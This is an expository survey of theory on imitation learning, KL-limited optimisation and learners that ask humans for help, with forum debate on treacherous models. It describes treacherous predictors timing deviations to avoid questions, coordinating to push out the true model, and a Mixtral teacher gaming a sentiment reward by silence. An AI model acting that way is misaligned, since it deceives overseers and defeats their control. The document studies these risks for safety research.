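The requirement that $\Pi$ contain the human's policy is hard to meet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, construct cases where it fails. In these cases, some candidate is within a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ of the human, but log-loss training returns one whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to the number of actions. If the best candidate has a squared distance of $10^{-7}$ and a run has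 1,000 actions, the trained imitator's squared distance could be on the order of $10^{-4}$, so the bound no longer keeps $m$ below one in a million.

In the worst case there is no bound, because a good candidate that gives zero probability to one thing the human did has infinite loss, so training rejects it. Rohatgi and colleagues show that every objective that adds up a loss for each action loses a factor of this size. A different estimator avoids this loss but takes too much computation to be practical.

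Training does better if the best candidate is close to the human in a stronger sense. A bound in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) adds $2\log(1+\chi^2)$ to the guarantee, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the human to the best candidate. This term is twice the order-two Rényi divergence in the same direction, so it is small only if the candidate covers what the human does. It can be small even if the candidate also does things the human never does.

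With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the guarantee can become uninformative. If the human always steers at exactly 10 degrees and the imitator at exactly 10.001, they never choose the same angle, so $d^2$ takes its maximum value of 2. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) avoids this by adding random noise to the expert's actions and fitting the imitator to the noisy actions.

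Recordings may also contain slips that we don't want the imitator to learn. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that the expert takes a careless action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and that the learner is meant to match the expert without these slips. They prove that the number of recordings must grow like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$ for a task of $T$ actions. If the chance of a slip is 1 percent at each of 1,000 actions, this factor is more than 20,000.

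The learner needs far fewer rounds of training if it acts for itself and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would take. Sriraman and colleagues show that the number of rounds then grows only polynomially with the length of the task. This approach also did better in their experiments with a noisy expert, which used long sums and school mathematics problems. The guarantee still bounds Hellinger distance, so the learner's probability of a catastrophe can exceed the expert's by an additive term.

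### A Bayesian imitator covers the human and adds to the human

An idealised learner might keep every candidate instead of choosing one. It gives each candidate $\nu$ a prior weight $w_\nu$, and predicts with the weighted average:

$$M(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x) \;\ge\; w\,H(x),$$

where $w$ is the weight on the human's true policy. The inequality holds because every other term in the sum is at least zero. So the imitator is never more than $1/w$ times less likely than the human to follow any course, which means that $D_\infty(H\|M) \le \log(1/w)$.

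The ratio has no similar upper bound. Suppose the prior gives 99.9 percent of its weight to the human's true policy and 0.1 percent to a rival that acts identically until someone attacks the company's backups, and then destroys the records. Recordings from months without an attack can't distinguish the two policies. When an attack comes, the mixture destroys the records with probability 0.001, a million times the human's rate in the running example. Even the max-divergence, the strictest measure, is only about 0.001 in the human-to-imitator direction.

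There is a limit on how much inhuman behaviour the mixture can predict in total. Let $a_t$ be the probability it gives, at step $t$, to actions the human would never take there. The human-to-imitator KL at that step is at least $-\log(1-a_t)$, which is at least $a_t$. These KLs add up to at most $\log(1/w)$ over the whole lifetime, so in histories that the human produces,

$$\mathbb{E}_H\Big[\sum_t a_t\Big] \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{w}.$$

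In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove a bound of this kind for a learner that predicts its environment, and note that it applies to any event that never happens in the true environment. The total is finite however long the learner runs, so inhuman predictions must eventually become rare. But if it takes 1,000 bits to specify the human and the prior halves with each bit, the total can be 693, which is far more than one catastrophe requires.

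### An optimiser that stays near the imitator

Suppose a developer trains a policy $P$ for reward and requires $\mathrm{KL}(P\|M) \le b$. In their paper on this practice, Cohen and colleagues write that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the base policy, a KL limit "ensures" it stays very unlikely.

That depends on the size of $b$. Suppose the base policy is a perfect copy of the human, with $h = 10^{-9}$. As we saw, a budget of 20.7 nats is then enough to make the catastrophe certain, and 10 nats is enough to make it happen in about half of runs. Keeping its probability below 1 percent requires a budget of at most 0.15 nats. With a budget of 10 nats, the same limit would require the base policy's probability to be below about $10^{-437}$. So the statement is right only when $b$ is far smaller than $\log(1/h)$, or when the outcome has probability zero under the base policy.

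Their definition of the limit is usefully stricter than the usual one. It takes the highest KL divergence over everything the environment might do, instead of the average, so the rare attack on the backups would count in full.

The more serious problem is that the base policy, the imitator, only approximates the human. KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so small KLs from human to imitator and from optimised policy to imitator don't guarantee a small KL from optimised policy to human. Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin example. The human's coin never lands heads, the imitator's lands heads with probability 0.005, and the optimised policy equals the imitator. The KL from human to imitator is 0.005 and the KL from optimised policy to imitator is zero, but the KL from optimised policy to human is infinite.

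The infinite divergence overstates the difference, since it would fall to 0.07 nats if the human caused the catastrophe once in a billion runs. The imitator's probability of catastrophe is 0.005 in both cases. A developer should worry that the imitator's mistake lets an optimiser make the catastrophe certain with much less divergence from its starting point. Starting from the imitator, this takes 5.3 nats, compared with 20.7 from a perfect copy of that human.

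The table shows the highest probability of catastrophe that an optimised policy can reach when both limits allow it, with $h = 10^{-9}$.

| Guarantee on the imitator | Imitator's highest $m$ | Optimiser with $b = 0.01$ | Optimiser with $b = 1$ | Nats that make catastrophe certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence at most 0.01 | $1.01 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.00079 | 0.059 | 20.7 |
| Max-divergence at most $\log 1000$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0016 | 0.095 | 13.8 |
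| Imitator-to-human KL at most 0.01 | 0.00079 | 0.0074 | 0.21 | 7.1 |
| Human-to-imitator KL at most 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.027 | 0.36 | 4.6 |

The last row is the one that ordinary training resembles.

### Waiting for something new

The paper's main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction in which each extra bit in a policy's shortest program halves its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues assume that the optimiser has an imperfect goal and that scoring close to the maximum on it is dangerous, for example because this requires seizing control of the reward. They ask how large a KL divergence from the imitator the optimiser needs to reach such a score.

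The proof works as follows.

1. Choose an event $E$ that has never happened before, such as a new kind of request.
2. For each program in the mixture, write a variant that acts identically until $E$ happens and from then on pursues the goal as well as it can.
3. The variant needs only a fixed number of extra bits, $\Delta$, to describe $E$, the goal, the score to aim for and a search procedure. Its prior weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
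4. Until $E$ happens, the two make the same predictions, so no training data can change the ratio of their weights.

When $E$ happens, the variants together hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the mixture's weight. The imitator is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as likely as the dangerous policy to do anything that policy does. Switching to the dangerous policy costs at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats. (The printed theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a weaker bound than the proof does.)

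The divergence required doesn't depend on how the human behaved, or directly on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer events that are still new, so $E$ might need a longer description. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event can simply be reaching a particular step number, and some very large numbers have short descriptions. Until the event occurs, the optimiser can copy the imitator, which adds no divergence, and save its whole budget.

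Because the argument bounds a ratio, it affects every kind of limit, including a cap on the ratio itself, but it damages some limits more than others. Suppose $\Delta$ is 30 bits and the mixture's probability of catastrophe is at the proof's minimum, about one in a billion. A best-of-1000 sampler could raise this to about one in a million, and an optimiser with a KL budget of 10 nats could raise it to about one half.

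A budget of 20 nats is only 29 bits, and a program that describes a new event, a goal and a planning procedure would probably be longer. The theorem gives an upper limit on the dangerous policy's divergence from the imitator, so it doesn't show that 20 nats is enough to allow that policy. It does show that collecting more demonstrations is a poor way to increase this divergence. A long-lived agent with a budget of hundreds of nats would be more concerning.

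Replacing KL with total variation would make things worse, because only the actions the optimiser rates best would then gain probability. If any other action gained probability, moving a little of that gain to one of the best-rated actions would raise the score without increasing the total variation, so the policy couldn't have been optimal.

### The silent teacher

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a second policy, with Mixtral as its base, wrote the teacher's. A small classifier scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

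The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty, but found it hard to tune. Once the teacher discovered a strategy that scored well, the reward far outweighed the penalty. They instead built the limit into the policy, giving it a KL budget for the whole conversation that it could not exceed. Three training runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but the researchers discarded one of the four because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

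The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence lets many replies fit into one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used enough at the start to establish mutual silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so staying quiet used very little of the budget. The teacher used another part of it to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it switched to silence only some of the time.

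GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy named first, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens, with the same total KL budget, left silence about as frequent at 10 nats and made it more frequent at 20. The lower KL per token would have suggested less frequent silence.

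They also argue that the teacher has moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, a policy within 10 nats of Mixtral can always do something only if Mixtral does it in at least one in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. This is plausible, but it is a guess about human transcripts, and the argument is strongest for a teacher that is always silent. If the teacher is silent in only half of its conversations, the argument holds only if human teachers do this in fewer than about one in two billion.

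A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and a crude reward made silence attractive. The researchers say that the experiment supports only part of their theory. The theory assumes that high-scoring behaviour is simple in general, but that is not why silence is simple. They did observe that Mixtral gives simple, inhuman patterns enough probability for an optimiser to find them and keep to them while diverging little from it.

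### Repairing the chain

We can see what would restore a guarantee by splitting the KL from the optimised policy to the human into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|H) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{M(x)}{H(x)}.$$

The first part is $\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)$, which the developer limits. The second is the average of $\log r$, the logarithm of the imitator's likelihood ratio, over what the optimised policy does. A bound on the imitator-to-human KL limits that average only over what the imitator does, and an optimiser can move to courses where $r$ is large. A cap on $r$ holds everywhere, so

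$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|H) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P\|M) + D_\infty(M\|H).$$

The same inequality holds if we replace both KL divergences with Rényi divergences of the same order, for any order above 1. If we use the max-divergence throughout, the inequality becomes the rule that upper bounds on probability ratios multiply.

For a single catastrophe, adding the two budgets can give a much weaker bound than applying them in turn. Suppose the imitator is at most 1,000 times as likely as the human to do anything, and the optimiser has a budget of 0.01 nats. The sum is 6.9 nats, which allows a catastrophe probability of 0.37. If we instead use the 1,000-fold cap to show that $m$ is at most $10^{-6}$, and then apply the optimiser's budget to that number, the bound is 0.0016, as in the table.

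In Cohen and colleagues' positive result, the extra term adds nothing to the bound. They replace the Bayesian imitator with a cautious one that, with high probability, never gives any action a higher probability than the human does. It assigns the leftover probability to asking for help. When this holds, $\log r$ is never positive, so any policy within $b$ nats of the imitator is also within $b$ nats of the human. The optimised policy therefore never takes an action that the human would never take.

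This fixes the imitator, but the size of the budget matters as much as before. If the imitator would ask for help in a tenth of runs, any policy that never asks has a KL of at least $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105 nats, from it. A developer who wants a budget of 0.01 nats must therefore let the optimiser ask for help too.

The researchers list several limits of their work. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator, and where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble of models as a substitute without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible account of the human. Staying near human behaviour may also rule out the best superhuman performance. Their negative results concern Solomonoff induction, which no real system carries out, though they think more careful and open-minded learners may come to share its problems.

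### Making novelty unattractive

Ebtekar and Cohen drop the KL limit and instead change the optimiser's prior. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a terrible reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new could lower its reward far more than raise it. Whenever its predicted value falls to $-1$ or below, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be human. It also hands over at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentor can do.

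The argument relies on the open-mindedness of Solomonoff induction, whose mixture includes a short program predicting that a new event $E$ will bring a reward of $-L$ forever. No past data can rule this out. If $E$ takes $K$ bits to describe, this possibility has a probability of at least about $2^{-K}$. When $L$ is larger than $2^{K}$ times a constant, this possibility lowers the predicted value below the threshold. The optimiser is then never the first to cause $E$, though a mentor might be.

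For a catastrophe with a simple description, this is stronger than any KL limit, because the optimiser adds nothing to the probability that its own action ever causes the catastrophe for the first time. The drawback is that $L$ must be very large. If $K$ and the constant total 30 bits, $L$ must be about a billion, and the upper bound on the number of safety handovers is proportional to $L$. With a planning horizon of 100 steps and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that bound is about 74 trillion. The actual number could be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

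Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent can't be computed exactly, that it avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty, and that it might build a successor without the same restraint. The human mentor takes over in situations that the agent's earlier actions helped create, and the mentor's probability of catastrophe there could be much higher than one in a billion.

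## A learner that asks the human when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, presents the cautious imitator used as a base policy in the previous section. This imitator takes the minimum of its models' predictions of the human, whereas a Bayesian imitator averages them. When the models disagree, it hands the decision to the human. Unlike consensus sampling, it learns as it acts, in an environment that never resets.

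### How it picks an action

The learner starts with a list of models of the human, each with a positive prior weight. The weights add up to 1. At each step it does the following.

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, counting only actions that the human chose.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The models kept form the top set, which never has more than $1/\alpha$ members.
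3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the query probability $\theta$, ask the human to choose the action.

Suppose three models predict what a human administrator would do about a damaged backup, and $\alpha$ is 0.01.

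| | Weight | Restore it | Wait | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.099 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Model C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Imitator, acting alone | | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

Model C is too unlikely to enter the top set. The imitator acts alone with probability 0.7, asks with probability 0.3, and deletes the backup only if the human chooses to. A weighted average of the three models would delete it about 3 percent of the time. With $\alpha = 0.0005$, model C would join the top set, and the imitator would always ask, because no action has positive probability under all three models.

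### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tried the design on an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives $3^{12}$ possible agents, or about half a million. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one.

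With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ and 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked the agent $487 \pm 53$ times on average over 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients make requests in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator handled about 96 percent of requests alone. This result is consistent with a client quitting in as many as 14 percent of runs, so it is weak evidence about rare events.

The example does show how many questions this caution requires. Each answer gives, on average, a third of a bit of evidence for distinguishing a probability of 1/3 from one of 2/3. Making a wrong model $10^{14}$ times less likely than the right one takes 46.5 bits, or about 140 answers per client. That is about 420 answers for three clients, which is close to the number observed. Squaring $\alpha$ to $10^{-28}$ would therefore only about double the number of questions in this example.

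### A cap at every step

Let $H(a)$ be the probability that the human takes action $a$ in the current situation. As long as the true model of the human is in the top set, the lowest probability in the set is at most $H(a)$. The imitator therefore takes the action on its own with probability at most $H(a)$. It also asks with probability $\theta$, and the human then takes the action with probability $H(a)$. Adding the two gives

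$$M(a) \;\le\; (1+\theta)\,H(a).$$

The extra $\theta$ can reflect a real increase in probability. Suppose every model gives deletion a probability of $10^{-9}$, but the models disagree about everything else, so the imitator almost always asks. The imitator deletes the backup on its own with probability $10^{-9}$, and the probability that it asks and the human then deletes the backup is nearly the same, so the total is almost twice the human's.

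If the surroundings and the human respond in the same way whoever chose the earlier actions, we can multiply these caps over a whole course of $t$ steps:

$$r(x) \;\le\; \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1+\theta_k) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t}\theta_k\Big).$$

If the query probabilities added up to at most 0.01 on every course, this would be a max-divergence guarantee with a budget of 0.01. What the paper proves about the query probabilities is weaker. Write $w$ for the prior weight of the true model and $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of actions. Theorem 1 says that, averaged over the imitator's runs,

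$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \theta_k^3\Big] \;\le\; s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The cube appears because the learner sees the human act only when it asks. Cohen and colleagues first prove that the squared disagreement among the top models has a finite sum when every observation is informative. Here only a fraction $\theta$ of the steps are informative, which adds a third factor of $\theta$.

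The imitator can ask infinitely many questions even if the cubes of its query probabilities have a finite sum. If the query probability at step $k$ were $1/\sqrt{k}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, and the product of the caps would grow without limit.

By Theorem 2, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. This is because the reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight starts at $1/w$ and does not rise on average when the human acts, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. If the true model does stay in the top set, then by Theorem 3 the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the human's, again in the sense that the sum of the cubed errors is finite.

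### How an average loses the constant factor

Theorem 1 limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities only on average over all runs, and the learner may ask unusually many questions in catastrophic runs. Let $m_E$ be the probability that the imitator causes the catastrophe while the true model stays in the top set throughout. The average of $\sum\theta_k^3$ among those runs can be as large as $s/m_E$, because they make up only a fraction $m_E$ of all runs.

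Over $t$ steps, the query probabilities in those runs can then add up to $t^{2/3}(s/m_E)^{1/3}$ on average. Putting this into the exponential cap gives

$$h \;\ge\; m_E\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t^2 s)^{1/3}}{m_E^{1/3}}\right).$$

The rarer the catastrophe, the larger the exponent, so the argument permits a larger amplification for exactly the events that we want to exclude. As $h$ shrinks with everything else fixed, the ceiling on $m_E$ approaches

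$$\frac{t^2 s}{\big(\log(1/h)\big)^3}.$$

This is Theorem 5, which the paper calls "Preserving Unlikeliness". As $h$ shrinks, the theorem's upper bound falls as $1/\log^3(1/h)$, which is faster than the $1/\log(1/h)$ rate from a KL budget but far slower than any power of $h$.

Theorem 4 bounds the imitator-to-human KL over the same $t$ steps by roughly $(t^2 s)^{1/3}$ nats, given that the true model stays in the top set. This bound keeps growing with $t$, although its average per step tends to zero.

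### Putting numbers into the theorem

Setting $m_E = 1$ in the inequality shows that the ceiling is below 1 only if

$$h \;<\; \exp\!\big(-(t^2 s)^{1/3}\big).$$

This is demanding even in a very easy case. With two actions, $w = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 1/4$, the value of $s$ is 7,680. The table compares the theorem with the crude cap that follows from $\theta \le 1$, under which the imitator is at most $2^t$ times as likely as the human to follow any course.

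| Steps, $t$ | Ceiling from the crude cap at $h = 10^{-9}$ | Theorem 5 gives a ceiling below 1 only if $h$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 10 | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-40}$ |
| 30 | none | $1.9 \times 10^{-83}$ |
| 1,000 | none | $10^{-857}$ |

For a single step in the running example, the theorem bounds the probability of catastrophe at 0.88, even though the imitator is at most twice as likely as the human to cause one. With these settings, the theorem improves on the crude cap only after about 23,000 steps, and only for events the human would cause less than once in $10^{6900}$ runs.

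Since $\alpha$ and $w$ are at most 1 and there are at least two actions, $s$ is at least 72. For $h = 10^{-9}$, the theorem's ceiling is therefore useless for any task of 12 steps or more, whatever the settings or the prior.

The theorem also leaves out runs in which the true model drops out of the top set. Including them gives

$$m \;\le\; m_E + \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

The last term is an additive allowance, like the total variation budget. It is one half in the easy case. Lowering it to $10^{-6}$ requires $\alpha = 5 \times 10^{-7}$, and the theorem's upper bound for a single step is then below 1 only if $h$ is below about $10^{-4{,}300{,}000}$.

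These failures come more from the proof than from the design. In the travel agency, if all the models start with equal weight, $s$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, while the sum of the cubed query probabilities can't have averaged much more than 487. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ "unfortunate" and say they don't know whether a better rate is possible.

### A human who is careful at every step

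The cap at each step gives a much better guarantee if we assume more about the human. Suppose that in every situation that could arise, the human's chance of causing the catastrophe at the next step is at most $p$. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator's chance at that step is at most $(1+\theta)p$. Adding up over $t$ steps,

$$m \;\le\; p\,\big(t + \text{expected number of questions}\big) + \frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

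With $p = 10^{-12}$ and 1,000 steps, the first term is at most $2 \times 10^{-9}$, twice the limit of $10^{-9}$ that the assumption gives for the human. No logarithm appears, because we never multiply the caps together.

The assumption requires more than a small $h$. A human might have a small $h$ only because dangerous situations rarely come up, as with the attack on the backups. If the human would handle such an attack badly, $p$ is large, and an imitator that ends up facing attacks more often could cause many more catastrophes. The theorem also has to cover these catastrophes and ones that build up through many individually ordinary steps.

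### What a constant factor costs in questions

Cohen announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). The inner alignment problem is that training might select a model with its own goals, which predicts the human correctly until a false prediction would serve those goals. Commenters called such models treacherous.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked what it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the human's. He guessed that the number of questions the learner asks must grow at least as fast as $1/\epsilon$. He had in mind a scheme in which many imitated humans consult one another, and thought that with $N$ of them $\epsilon$ might have to be as small as $1/N$. The $N$ factors could multiply, and with $\epsilon = 1/N$ their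 product would be $(1+1/N)^N$, which stays below 2.72.

Cohen doubted that one could do better than $1/\epsilon$, but had no proof. He thought, also without proof, that the design could achieve a factor of $1+\epsilon$, and he was 75 percent confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique. When Christiano asked how much data would bring the KL divergence down to a chosen level, Cohen answered that no amount of data would make his bound approach zero. This is because $s$ cannot be less than 72.

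This design achieves a factor of $1+\epsilon$ if the query probabilities add up to at most about $\epsilon$ over the run. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, that means an average of at most about one question per hundred runs. A developer could meet this condition by letting the human act alone at first, which keeps the ratio at exactly 1, and handing over to the imitator only when the models almost completely agree. How long the human must act alone is an open question.

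### The weight of the true model

Christiano also worried about the prior weight $w$. In his example, there are $N$ equally likely models of the human, only one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. On one unknown decision, all the wrong models agree on a catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with all the rest. Every decision therefore has exactly one dissenting model, and the learner has no way to identify the decision where the dissenter is correct, so it has to ask about all $N$. Since $w = 1/N$ here, it asks $1/w$ questions. Christiano suspected that $w$ for a real human might be below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

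Cohen agreed that the worst case requires at least this many questions and that his own bound was worse, since the bound in Theorem 1 grows like $1/w^4$ when $\alpha$ is set in proportion to $w$. But he found the example "pretty preposterous" as a picture of real learning. Most wrong models make different predictions about ordinary behaviour, so each answer from the human eliminates a large fraction of them, and the number of questions grows only with $\log(1/w)$, as in the travel agency example.

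The dispute then moved to the models that survive this phase because they predict ordinary behaviour perfectly. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a different algorithm for them. Let $v$ be the total prior weight of treacherous models. For a human who never acts randomly and chooses between two actions, her learner acts alone if every remaining model agrees, or if one action leads the other by more than $v$ in prior weight. Treacherous models could not have produced such a lead by themselves. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is on the order of

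$$\log\frac{1}{v} + \frac{v}{w}.$$

If treacherous models have a total weight of 0.001 and the true model has a weight of one in a million, the number of questions is about 1,000, rather than the million that $1/w$ would give.

Christiano accepted this for humans who don't act randomly, but expected $(v/w)^2$ for humans who do, because a treacherous model could shift probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious error. He also thought there was a significant chance that $v/w$ is $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the method hopeless.

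Cohen expected $v/w$ to be small because a treacherous model has to compute both what the human would do and when to deviate. The part that predicts the human should be a shorter program on its own, with a higher prior weight. Christiano replied that a part isn't always shorter than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. If the shortest treacherous model were 100 bits shorter than the honest one, padding it with junk would give around $2^{100}$ treacherous models no longer than the honest one. Neither could settle this question, which matters more than the choice of algorithm.

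A learner may not need to ask many questions even if many of its models are treacherous. If a thousand of them deviate at the same step, one answer from the human exposes them all. Cohen argued that each model would deviate when it had the most to gain, and that none would benefit from deviating at a different time to exhaust the human's patience. Christiano replied that if every good moment triggers a question, a competent model would do better to choose a moment less likely to trigger one. With a billion such models and a billion questions available, the learner would still be vulnerable to about the billionth-best opportunity for harm.

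Evan Hubinger suggested that treacherous models might instead cooperate by imitating the human perfectly until the true model fell out of the top set, then all deviating at once. Cohen replied that a small enough $\alpha$ prevents this. Theorem 2 supports his reply, but leaves a failure probability of up to $\alpha/w$.

Koen Holtman gave an example in which $\alpha$ is too large. With $10^{10}$ equally weighted models and $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the top set contains 10,000 arbitrarily chosen models and almost certainly excludes the true one. If those 10,000 all deviate from it in the same way, the imitator can kill the human without asking. The human then can't answer any later questions, and the learner correctly concludes that its demonstrator does nothing. With $\alpha = 10^{-11}$, the top set contains every model, including the true one, so the imitator asks before acting.

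### When no model is right

All five theorems assume realizability, which means that the human's true policy is one of the models. Cohen and colleagues say this assumption is infeasible in many contexts. They hope that if the best available model of the human rarely causes a catastrophe, the imitator will rarely cause one too, but they don't prove this.

Without realizability, the models can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose none of them captures how carefully the administrator behaves during an attack on the backups. They may all predict the same reckless command, and the imitator will then issue it without asking. Christiano expected any practical version of the result would have to deal with this case, and was unsure whether the mathematics Kosoy proposed for it would work.

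Neural networks raise a similar problem. Hubinger objected that the paper had assumed the inner alignment problem away, then withdrew the objection when Rohin Shah pointed out that Bayesian updating stands in for the training process. Hubinger still worried that ordinary training finds one network that predicts well without keeping track of the alternatives. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger replied that networks trained similarly tend to behave alike, so they may share the same error. Cohen agreed that they could, and claimed only a theoretical solution for idealised Bayesian learners.

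Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which asking for help worked. In a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues, an imitator was more robust when it deferred to the demonstrator whenever several networks disagreed. All the experiments they cite used environments that restart, where a crash does little harm.

Asking can itself also cause problems. Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking is always safe, though she said that one should question this assumption. Christiano worried that many aligned systems might stop to ask at the same time.

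### Later results

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same reasoning about the true model's weight to judge actions proposed by another agent. Its models are theories of the world, each with an estimate of how likely an action is to cause harm. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, that theory stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. The highest estimate of harm in the top set is then at least as high as the true probability of harm, so a guard can block an action when that estimate is too high. The guarantee involves no product over steps, but it can still fail with probability at most $\delta$.

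In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when a learner can safely stop asking. They calculate the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying together the chances for each round. They prove that in general, any algorithm either constantly asks its mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that can be learned when mistakes are harmless, their algorithm's rate of asking tends to zero as the task gets longer. So does its regret, the shortfall in its chance of avoiding catastrophe compared with the mentor's.

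*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this model with a learner that asks for help in unfamiliar situations and acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about. The paper explains that total regret has to shrink towards zero because, when harm is irreversible, even a constant total can mean a catastrophe. In most learning problems, only the average regret per round has to shrink.

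The guarantee is still additive even if the regret tends to zero, so the regret would have to fall to about $10^{-6}$ to meet the target of $10^{-6}$, however careful the mentor is.
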